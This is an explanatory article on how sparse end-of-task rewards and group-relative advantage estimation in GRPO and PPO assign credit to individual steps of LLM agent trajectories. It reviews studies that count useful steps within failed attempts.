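# Sparse and Discounted Rewards in Agent Training: Why a Failed Trajectory Can Contain Good Actions

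## How an agent is trained from the result of a task

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. AI developers have applied this method to large language models since about 2022. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three phases: training on single replies with a score that reflects human preferences, training on mathematical and other reasoning with a score for the correct final answer, and training agents. An agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps, for example by calling tools, running commands or clicking on web pages.

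An agent may make dozens of decisions in one attempt at a task, but it is often trained on a single score given at the end for success or failure. That score does not show which decisions helped and which hurt. How much an agent can learn from a failure depends on how the training algorithm handles this missing information.

### States, steps and trajectories

Agent training takes its vocabulary from general reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on the subject, gives the standard definitions. A state, s, is a complete description of the world at one moment. For an agent that repairs software, the state includes every file on the machine and everything that has happened so far. The agent normally receives only part of the state, called an observation. For example, it knows the contents of a file only after opening it. Papers tend to write s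 for both, and the distinction matters only when something hidden from the agent affects the result.

The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s. Here the policy is the language model, and training changes its parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so one could treat every token as an action. Work on agents more often counts one complete response as one action. A step is then one such response, with the action in it, followed by the environment's reply. In the experiments of Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, for instance, a response can run to 512 tokens, in which the model first reasons about its situation and then gives one command. A trajectory is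 one whole attempt, from the first step to the last:

τ = (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_T, a_T, r_T)

where rₜ is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps. "Episode" and "rollout" mean the same thing.

A small invented case makes this concrete. A coding agent receives a report of a bug and has to submit a fix. Its attempt has five steps:

1. The agent searches the code and opens the right file, the one that contains the bug.
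2. It writes a short script that reproduces the bug.
3. It edits the wrong function in that file.
4. It runs a test that has nothing to do with the bug, and the test passes.
5. It submits the fix, which fails the project's tests for the bug.

Real attempts are much longer. According to Zhang, an attempt at a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, takes 20 to more than 100 steps and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. A school-level mathematics problem takes one response of 200 to 800 tokens.

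### One score at the end

An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of a trajectory. It is the usual example of a sparse reward, which is zero at almost every step. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the strict version, in which rₜ = 0 at every step before the last and the final reward r_T is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software agent above receives 0 five times. The first four zeros mean only that the attempt has not finished, while the fifth means that it failed.

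Developers score long tasks this way largely because a result is easier to check than the steps that led to it. A program can run the project's tests on a submitted fix, but most of the earlier steps have no comparable check. Zhang contrasts this with mathematics, where a reader can often verify that one line follows from the last. The value of a web search or a click on a link depends on what it leads to. In the software example, a grader would need to know already where the bug was to reward step 1, and rewarding every passing test would mean rewarding step 4, which achieved nothing.

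Two simulated environments appear throughout research on this problem. One is ALFWorld, introduced by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), which presents household chores as a text game. The agent reads a goal, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, then moves around and handles objects by typing commands such as "goto", "clean" and "heat". There are six types of task, and Feng and colleagues allow up to 50 steps per attempt.

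*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. The agent must search, browse, select options such as size and colour, and buy an item that fits a written instruction. The agent receives a reward only when it buys an item. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 according to how well the item's type, attributes, options and price match the instruction, and 1 counts as success.

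Researchers often change these rewards for training. Feng and colleagues gave 10 for success and 0 for failure in both environments, so buying a shirt in the right style but the wrong size received a reward of 0. They also subtracted 0.1 for an invalid action, such as a command that the environment does not accept. Because this penalty arrives during an attempt, their reward is not strictly sparse. But the penalty applies only to invalid actions, so a valid command that takes the agent to the wrong room receives no immediate penalty.

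### Return, value and advantage

To learn from a late reward, an algorithm has to connect it with earlier steps. The simplest connection is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end:

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step it lies in the future. Xu and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, which turns discounting off. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the return is the same from every step of a trajectory. In the software example, it is 0 from both step 1 and step 5.

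The return describes what happened in one attempt. Three further quantities describe what the policy can expect on average:

- The value, V(s), is the return the current policy can expect from state s. When the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is simply the probability that the agent will go on to succeed.
- The action value, Q(s, a), is the return the policy can expect after taking action a in state s. The agent takes this one action, whether or not the policy would normally favour it, and then continues as usual.
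- The advantage is the difference between them: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

Suppose that after reproducing the bug, the software agent edits the right function half the time and the wrong one half the time. It would succeed in 80% of attempts after the right edit and in 20% after the wrong one, since it sometimes notices the mistake. The value of the state before the edit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The right edit has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and the wrong edit has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

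An advantage is always defined relative to a particular policy. If the agent became better at noticing a wrong edit, the action value of that edit would rise, even though the edit would be just as wrong. In each state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action, because V is the average of Q over the policy's choices.

### From advantages to a better policy

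Nobody can read V or Q off a running agent. A training algorithm has to estimate the advantage from sampled trajectories, and a hat marks the estimate: Âₜ. What the algorithm then does with the estimate is fairly standard. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the rule, known as the policy gradient:

ĝ = average over sampled steps of [ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ ]

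The first factor, ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ), is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The second factor, the estimate Âₜ, sets the sign and size of the change. A positive estimate raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it, and doubling the estimate doubles the size of the change. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, making one action less likely makes others more likely. When the action is a whole response, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so Âₜ multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability.

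REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, replaces Âₜ with the return of the whole trajectory. With rewards of 1 and 0, a successful attempt makes all its actions more likely, and a failed attempt contributes nothing because its return is zero. In practice, algorithms subtract an estimate of the expected return, called a baseline, to make the updates less noisy. When the baseline is above zero, a failed attempt gets a negative value, so the update makes its actions less likely.

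Two ways of supplying the comparison dominate the training of language models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict V(s). The training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and a target that comes from the rewards. With a critic, the algorithm can estimate the advantage of a step from the change in predicted value:

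δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In the software example, with γ = 1, an accurate critic would predict 0.5 before the wrong edit and 0.2 after it. The edit earns no immediate reward, so δ₃ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is the advantage calculated above. PPO typically adds the differences from later steps to this one, with less weight on each successive step, so that the estimate does not depend on a single pair of predictions.

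PPO also limits how far one round of training can move the policy. It divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio has moved a set amount in the favoured direction, typically 20%, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

A critic is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which reports work on a language model for mathematics, notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy and so adds a heavy load of memory and computation. It may also be hard to train, since the critic should be accurate at every token while usually only the last token receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates and drops the critic. GRPO samples a group of G attempts at the same task, scores each one, and compares each score with the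 rest of the group:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. Every token of attempt i receives the same Âᵢ. The group's average reward replaces the critic's prediction, but it estimates how often the policy succeeds only from the starting point, not from the states along the way.

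If the agent tries to fix the software bug eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success receives (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure receives about −0.58. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same results as 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, it receives about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

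Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Feng and colleagues, who used groups of eight, point out that it can give very easy and very hard tasks disproportionately large updates, because nearly all the scores in such a group are the same, which makes the standard deviation small. They tested their own method, which builds on GRPO, with and without the division. Leaving it out helped on some of the harder tasks and made little difference elsewhere.

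### The credit-assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. The name goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), which described the difficulty of "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it.

PPO attempts this through the critic's predictions, so the result can be only as good as those predictions. In its basic form, GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. In the group with two successes, each of the failed repair's five steps receives −0.58, so the agent becomes less likely to edit the wrong function, but also less likely to open the right file and reproduce the bug.

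## What counts as a good step in a failed trajectory, and how common it is

Opening the right file looks like a good step even though the repair failed, and few people would ask for a definition of "good" before agreeing. Anyone who wants to count such steps, or reward them, needs one. At least four definitions are available:

- A step is good if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it beats the current policy's average choice in the same state.
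- A step is good if a perfect agent could still complete the task afterwards. Textbooks write this best-case value as V*(s), the highest return that any policy could expect from state s.
- A step is good if it shortens the distance to the goal, counted in steps along the shortest route to success.
- A step is good if a human judge who reads the record of the attempt calls it correct.

The policy-gradient rule uses the advantage. Best-case value, distance and human judgement are substitutes that are often easier to obtain. For example, a person can judge a step by reading the transcript, while estimating its advantage takes many further attempts or a trained critic.

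### The failed repair under each definition

Suppose that the coding agent has a 0.30 chance of fixing the bug when it starts. (These invented values cover the whole attempt and replace the ones used earlier for the edit alone.) Its chance rises to 0.50 once it has opened the right file and to 0.70 once it has reproduced the bug. The wrong edit cuts the chance to 0.10, because this agent seldom goes back to question an edit. Then the irrelevant test passes, which makes a second look even less likely, and the chance falls to 0.05. Submitting the fix brings it to 0. The five changes are:

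+0.20, +0.20, −0.60, −0.05, −0.05

Each change equals the step's advantage, because the same command on the same files always has the same effect here. Two of the five changes are positive, so the failed trajectory contains two good steps.

The changes must sum to −0.30, the final chance of success minus the initial one (0 − 0.30), because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to divide responsibility for a failure among its steps. Each step's share is the drop in the chance of success at that step, divided by the initial chance. The wrong edit has a share of 200%, the two good steps have about −67% each, and the last two steps have about 17% each. The edit's share exceeds 100% because it destroyed the gains from the first two steps as well as most of the agent's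 initial chance.

So a failed attempt must lose, overall, exactly the agent's starting chance of success. The identity doesn't limit how many gains the attempt can contain. A successful attempt from the same start must gain 0.70 overall, and it can contain losses.

If the environment is partly random, a change in value is no longer the same as an advantage. A web search may be the best available action and still time out, so the value falls even though the agent chose well.

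The other definitions classify the same five steps differently. The table assumes that the agent must open a file before editing it, that it must undo the wrong edit, and that it has plenty of steps left. The shortest route from the start has three steps: open the file, edit the right function, and submit.

| Step | Advantage | Best-case value afterwards | Shortest route afterwards | Likely human verdict |
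|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the right file | +0.20 | 1 | 2 steps | Correct |
| 2. Reproduces the bug | +0.20 | 1 | 2 steps | Correct |
| 3. Edits the wrong function | −0.60 | 1 | 3 steps | Incorrect |
| 4. Runs an irrelevant test | −0.05 | 1 | 3 steps | Neutral or incorrect |
| 5. Submits the fix | −0.05 | 0 | None | Incorrect |

Best-case value is a very lenient standard here, because a perfect agent would undo the wrong edit, so only the submission does any damage. The standard is stricter when actions can't be undone, such as deleting a file that has no backup or buying the wrong shirt. Distance undervalues step 2, writing a script to reproduce the bug. The script is not on the shortest route, because an agent that already knew the answer would skip it, but for the real agent it is worth as much as finding the file.

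### Where the definitions come apart

A sensible search that finds nothing is a common source of disagreement about what counts as a good step. For example, an ALFWorld agent that needs a mug opens a likely cupboard, but the mug is in the next one. A human judge would probably call this reasonable. The search brings the agent no closer to the goal, though a perfect agent could still finish from there. Its advantage depends on what the agent usually does. The search is worse than the agent's average choice if the agent usually tries the right cupboard first, but it may be better if the agent usually wanders between rooms, since it rules out one place. The advantage also depends on where the mug is, which the agent could not know, so a sensible guess can have a negative advantage through bad luck.

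Some steps help only an agent that can follow up on them. Suppose the coding agent runs a debugger and gets a memory trace that points to the faulty line. An expert would then be one edit from the solution, but an agent that cannot read the trace has used up a step and filled its working context with text it cannot use. The step counts as good by distance and by best-case value, and a human judge might also rate it as good, but its advantage for this agent is zero or below.

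A necessary step can also have zero advantage. If the agent always opens the right file, its chance of success beforehand already accounts for that step, so taking it doesn't change the chance. A habitual mistake can have zero advantage for the same reason. If the agent always edits the wrong function, its chance of success was just as low before the edit.

### Counting steps that make progress

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, counted steps in ALFWorld at an early stage of training, with eight attempts per task and up to 50 steps in each. About 22.0% of the steps in failed attempts contributed to progress on the task. At that rate, a failed attempt that ran for all 50 steps would contain 11 steps of progress. In successful attempts, about 65.3% of the steps did not contribute and 34.7% did, so the share of useful steps was only about 13 percentage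 points higher than in failed attempts.

Cheng and colleagues do not define "progress" for this count, in either the main text or the appendix. The nearest candidate is the distance that their training method, GraphGPO, uses to score steps. It merges identical states from all attempts at a task into one map, and the distance of a state is the cost of the cheapest recorded route from there to success. With every step costing 1, as in their experiments:

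d(s) = the smallest value of 1 + d(s′) over all recorded steps from s to a next state s′

The distance is 0 at the goal and infinite at any state with no recorded route to the goal. In an example with two attempts at one task, the failed attempt goes directly from the starting state to a state one step from success, while the successful attempt reaches that state by a detour. The failed attempt then moves to a state with no recorded route to the goal, but its first action was still better than the successful attempt's.

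If the 22.0% was calculated with this measure, it probably leaves out some good steps. The measure counts a state as having a route to the goal only if one of the sampled attempts found one, so when all eight attempts fail, none of their steps can count as progress. Groups with no success would be common at the start of training. The smaller of the two text models that Cheng and colleagues trained on ALFWorld completed 4.1% of its tasks with prompting alone. At that rate, if every task were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail in about seven groups out of ten.

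The 65.3% is not an error rate, because many of the steps without progress in successful attempts may have been sensible exploration. An agent that has to find a mug will open some wrong cupboards, and a distance measure does not count learning that they are empty as progress.

### Counting steps that people call correct

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, relied on human judgement instead. Annotators labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts by five language models on 200 tasks. The tasks came in equal numbers from four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and GAIA contains harder research questions. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, and τ²-Bench tests long customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's policy.

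Each step received one of three labels. A label of +1 marks a step that was correct and clearly advanced the task, or one in which the agent found and fixed an earlier mistake. A label of 0 marks a reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as a request to a valid web address that returns an error. A label of −1 marks a step that was wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misread a result, invented evidence or repeated a failed action without changing anything.

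The neutral label is meant for exploration, but its limits are hard to define. Fan and colleagues distinguish acceptable exploration (0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from exhaustive searches that the task requires (+1), so a search that finds nothing could receive any of the three labels. They also instruct language models applying the same scheme to judge each step using only the information available up to that point.

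Two annotators labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. The annotators could see suggested labels from three language models, which might have raised their agreement. To check this, a separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The final labels also differed from each model's labels on more than a quarter of steps. The annotators therefore did not just copy the suggestions, though seeing them may have raised agreement somewhat.

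| Benchmark | Correct steps in failures | Incorrect steps in failures | Incorrect steps in successes | Average steps, failures | Average steps, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 64.6% | 14.0% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 62.6% | 12.4% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 31.9% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 48.0% | 8.0% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

Depending on the benchmark, about a quarter to nearly two thirds of the steps in failed trajectories were correct. At the τ²-Bench rate, a failed conversation of average length would include about seven correct steps. Successful trajectories had errors in only 4% to 14% of steps.

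A labelling rule explains part of this pattern. Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The failed repair would get +1, +1, −1, −1, −1. If a customer-service agent misreads a booking number and then competently looks up the fare rules for the wrong booking, each lookup would get −1.

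This error-propagation rule lowers the share of correct steps in failures, most of all when mistakes come early. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many attempts went wrong at the first step, often because the agent made a malformed tool call or had no workable search strategy. First errors in τ²-Bench tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request. The gap between roughly 26% and 47% may therefore reflect the timing of the first mistake as much as the quality of the work.

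The rule also weakens one of Fan and colleagues' conclusions. They infer from the high share of incorrect steps in failures that failure comes from "the accumulation of local mistakes" and not from a single error. But under their rule a single uncorrected error produces a long run of −1 labels, so the high share could come from either one mistake with many consequences or many independent mistakes.

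Early stopping, by contrast, raises the share of correct steps. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could add more errors. For example, a weak agent might make three sound searches and then give a wrong answer, so three of its four steps are correct. A stronger agent might make the same three searches, misread a page and spend eight more steps acting on the misreading. Only three of its 12 steps are correct, although both attempts contain the same amount of good work. BFCL's rules may also inflate its 64.3%, because they cut some failures short by ending a round as soon as the model responds without calling a tool.

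A narrower definition of error gives a very different result. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, labelled 88 failed attempts at tool-use tasks. They marked a step only if it was wrong given what came before, the agent never corrected it, and it contributed to the failure. A first unsuccessful search counted as exploration, while repeating the same search counted as an error. They did not require that fixing the step alone would have saved the attempt, since several errors can combine and annotators cannot rerun the attempt to check. On average they marked 1.56 of 7.32 steps, or about 21%. The other 79% includes steps that did nothing as well as steps that helped, and the labels do not separate the two.

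The figures from Cheng and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues are still not comparable. The studies use different criteria: one counts most steps in successful attempts as making no progress, and the other counts nearly all of them as correct. Opening an empty cupboard, for example, makes no progress by distance, but a human judge would not call it an error. The ALFWorld agent was also a small model near the start of its training, exploring rooms for up to 50 steps. The tool-using agents included finished models as strong as GPT-5, and their successful attempts at HotpotQA took fewer than three steps on average. In addition, only AgentProcessBench penalizes later steps for an earlier mistake.

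### Partial progress in software and web tasks

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared failed software fixes by three coding agents with the fixes that the projects' developers had accepted, using two subsets of SWE-bench. On the Lite subset, between 72.5% and 81.4% of failed attempts changed every file that the accepted fix had changed. On the Verified subset, whose tasks people had checked for solvability, the range was 59.3% to 67.1%. Most failed attempts therefore got at least as far as step 1 of the running example.

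Far fewer reached the right function (18.0% to 27.2% on Lite and 13.8% to 16.1% on Verified). The other attempts may not have gone wrong by then, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place, and only 21% to 34% of successful fixes changed the same functions as the accepted one. The comparison also ignores any extra files that the agent changed, so an agent that also edited many unrelated files would still count as having found the right ones.

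Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people checked and finalised each one. In half of the failures, the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the outcome, occurred by step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was around step 12, and visible signs of trouble appeared around step 16. Attempts in the whole collection, including successes, average about 35 steps. A typical failure thus had a short stretch of potentially useful work before the decisive error and a much longer stretch after it. The steps before the decisive error were not necessarily all good, since the agent may have made other errors earlier.

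Web agents can get further before they fail. *WebArena-Lite* is a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) analyzes 40 failures in which GPT-5.5 used all 25 allowed actions. On average, the agent's furthest verified progress was 56.2% of the task. It reached at least 80% in eight of the 40 failures and 100% in none.

### Measuring the agent's own chances

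These counts all rely on distance, human judgement or comparison with a known solution. Shen and colleagues came closest to measuring the advantage. They took 47 failed attempts by a coding agent, all on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight tries. For selected steps in each attempt, they rebuilt the exact state of the machine and let the agent continue from there many times, with the steps it had left. The proportion of continuations that succeed estimates V at that point. They ran 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per failed attempt.

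They then asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each attempt. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. They also tested ten steps marked by a human annotator, who labelled a subset of the attempts, and found no fall at five of them. That sample is small, but the result is consistent with the one from the language models.

These judges may have been right about the code. An incorrect step can still have an advantage near zero if the task is already lost, if the agent usually notices and repairs the mistake, or if it makes the same mistake nearly every time. Of the models' 162 labels, 43 came after the point where the agent had almost no chance of success.

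There is less evidence for steps that clearly improve the agent's chances. Shen and colleagues found a rise larger than the statistical uncertainty in only two of the 47 failures, whereas the agent's chances in the invented repair rise from 0.30 to 0.70 before collapsing. Their design was much better at detecting large drops than modest gains. Initial estimates used eight continuations at each point, and with four successes in eight, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.78, which is wide enough to hide a real gain of 0.20.

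Still, one would expect few large gains from an agent that already handles the early stages of a repair reliably. Finding the right file is correct and necessary, but such an agent does it routinely. Many of the correct steps that people identify in failures may be similarly routine, with an advantage close to zero. An exact method would leave their probability roughly unchanged, while a uniform penalty lowers it.

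## What happens when every step gets the same score

Two of the five steps in the failed repair raised the agent's chance of success, but GRPO gives all five the same negative score. In the group of eight attempts with two successes, that score is about −0.58, while every step of a successful attempt receives about +1.73.

The advantages of the five steps were +0.20, +0.20, −0.60, −0.05 and −0.05. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, puts them on GRPO's scale: +0.46, +0.46, −1.39, −0.12 and −0.12. GRPO instead gives every step −0.58. It therefore penalizes opening the right file and reproducing the bug, which should both have positive scores. The penalty for the wrong edit is less than half of what it should be, and the penalty for each of the last two steps is about five times what it should be. In successful attempts, every step receives +1.73, including the useless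 ones.

The size of the penalty depends on how often the agent succeeds. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success receives √((1 − p)/p) and each failure receives −√(p/(1 − p)). If seven of eight attempts succeed, the one failure receives −2.65 at every step. Good steps in a failed attempt therefore receive the largest penalty on tasks the agent has almost mastered.

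### Why uniform credit is right on average

A wrong score in one attempt does little harm if the scores are right on average over many attempts. The simplest form of the algorithm meets this condition, which is the best argument for giving every step the same score.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at its first step, each with probability one half. It succeeds 40% of the time after action A and 10% after action B. The baseline is its overall success rate, 0.25. Without the division by the standard deviation, every success receives 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and every failure receives −0.25, whichever action came first.

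Most attempts that begin with A fail, so in 60% of its appearances the update pushes the better action down. But a success counts for three times as much as a failure, and the mean signal for A is

0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15

A's mean score equals its advantage, 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. B's mean score is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, which is also its advantage. Over enough attempts A becomes more likely, although the algorithm never identifies which step of any attempt was good.

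Later steps need one more argument. With a baseline equal to the coding agent's true starting chance, 0.30, every step of the failed repair would receive 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. This is also the sum of the five advantages. Uniform credit thus charges each step with the shortfall of the whole attempt: step 1 receives its own +0.20 plus −0.50 from the other four steps. When the environment's replies are not random, the same is true of any attempt:

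signal at step t = Aₜ + advantages of earlier steps + advantages of later steps

The advantages from later steps average to zero over many attempts, because advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. Those from earlier steps may not, but the agent made those choices before reaching step t, so they add the same amount to the signal for every action available there. This shared amount has no average effect, because the action probabilities must add up to 1.

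For example, suppose the coding agent is about to edit a function. It makes the right edit 75% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. It goes on to succeed after 90% of right edits and 10% of wrong ones, so its chance of success before the edit is 0.70. The advantage is therefore +0.20 for the right edit and −0.60 for the wrong one. Measured against the starting baseline of 0.30, the average signals are +0.60 and −0.20. Both are 0.40 too high, but they still differ by the correct amount, 0.80, and only that difference changes the agent's preference between the edits.

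Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) formalise this defence in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The estimated gradient is correct on average with any baseline that does not depend on the response being scored. A group's mean depends slightly on that response because it includes the response's reward, but this only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, or by 7/8 in a group of eight. As groups grow, the error of the estimate approaches that of an ideal algorithm that knows the agent's true success rate on each task. They consider the 64 attempts per task used in *DeepSeekMath* enough to make the remaining difference negligible.

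The ideal algorithm in this comparison is given the agent's chances of success at the start of a task, but no information about the states along the way. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no baseline limited in this way does better than the group mean when groups are large. The proof doesn't cover baselines that change from step to step, such as a critic's predictions.

Their main analysis also leaves out three parts of standard GRPO: dividing by the standard deviation, reusing each batch for several updates, and penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats the division as an adaptive step size, which mostly changes how much each task counts. Reusing batches matters more for the guarantee, because after the first update the attempts come from an older policy. The limit on update size also discards some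 of the signal, so the exact result for the simple algorithm no longer applies.

### What the average costs

Being right on average is worth little to an agent that sees too few attempts. In the example with two actions, the signal for A is always either +0.75 or −0.25, and its standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. After n appearances of A, the standard error of the mean is 0.49/√n. For +0.15 to stand two standard errors from zero, n must be about

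(2 × 0.49 / 0.15)² ≈ 43

Smaller advantages require far more appearances, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. If A led to success 30% of the time and B 20%, A's advantage would be 0.05 and the agent would need about 336 appearances. Training updates the agent after every batch, regardless of whether it has reached that number, and many of the updates are in the wrong direction for a given step.

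Longer tasks add noise, because each step's signal includes the advantages of all the others. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares this accumulation to a random walk in which every term is multiplied by the same uncertain final reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives an upper limit on the noise relative to the true gradient, and this limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. The batch size needed for a reliable update can grow with it. The actual noise depends on the task and may be below this limit. The derivation assumes that the true gradient does not shrink as tasks get longer, and in the paper's control tasks the gradient grew.

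A baseline taken from the start of the task also adds noise. This noise cancels on average, as in the editing example, but no small batch contains actions in exactly their expected proportions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of instability in long tasks and finds that rare actions amplify it because their log-probabilities have very large gradients.

Low success rates make the problem worse. *h1* (2025) models a task as a series of stages that must all succeed. For long tasks in this model, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the task's chance of success. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, adding ten stages cuts the task's chance of success by about two thirds, so keeping the ratio constant would take nearly three times as many attempts.

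Final scores can still contain enough information to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from them is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. Their method fits a model of step rewards whose sum matches each attempt's final score, then trains on the fitted rewards. The method works only if the recorded attempts cover the states and actions that the trained policy would reach, and the model can represent the true step rewards.

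The polynomial factors are also substantial. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the error grows with H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps, and falls with the square root of the number of attempts. With everything else equal, a task ten times longer needs 1,000 times as many attempts for the same guarantee. They conclude that any practical gap probably comes from the algorithms. Their own method estimates a reward for each step, so this conclusion doesn't justify giving every step the same credit.

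### Small groups and groups with no success

Agent training often uses groups of eight or fewer, because each attempt is expensive. A group with no success provides no signal, and small groups often have none. The following shares assume independent attempts with the same chance of success:

| Agent's success rate | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 64 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
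| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | Almost none |

At a 5% success rate, then, two thirds of the groups provide no learning signal, so the algorithm neither penalises nor reinforces the good steps in those attempts. Most of the remaining groups (83%) contain exactly one success. After the division, every step of that attempt receives +2.65, including any detours. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that such updates are noisy because everything the agent learns about success comes from one example.

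*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that, for agents that operate a phone's screen, groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. Some tasks remain so hard that every attempt fails, while others become so easy that every attempt succeeds, and neither kind provides a training signal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. This may be weak evidence of causation, since a weaker model would fail every attempt on more problems and score worse anyway.

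*Selective Rollout* (2026) observes that when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, no baseline calculated from that group can produce a training signal. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples new tasks until the batch is full, but the discarded attempts have already used compute. At a 5% success rate, the agent would make about 24 attempts for every usable group of eight. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another approach, RL-ZVP, which builds a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. This allows training to continue, but uncertainty about a step doesn't measure how the step affected the outcome.

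Even groups with mixed results give a biased estimate of the task's difficulty. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group of eight with at least one success must show a success rate of at least 12.5%. If the true rate is 5%, the baseline in every such group is too high. Before the division, a success then receives about +0.83 on average instead of the correct +0.95. A failure receives about −0.145 instead of −0.05, nearly three times the correct penalty.

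This is compatible with the claim that uniform credit is right on average. The excess penalty in mixed groups balances the missing penalty in groups where everything fails, and Yang and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased when all groups count. Discarding groups whose scores are all the same doesn't change the direction of the expected update, because they contributed zero to it. The average update is correct, but it consists of many zeros and occasional updates that penalize failure too heavily. Yang and colleagues improved results on five mathematics benchmarks by giving more weight to hard tasks, which suggests that the balance between tasks could be better.

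### Penalties that spread to correct responses

The calculation of 43 appearances assumed that the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. A coding agent almost never does, because a small difference in an early command makes all later states new. Training still works because a neural network generalises, so an update to one response also changes the probability of similar responses in similar situations. Evidence from many attempts can therefore add up, but penalising a wrong response can also make a similar correct one less likely.

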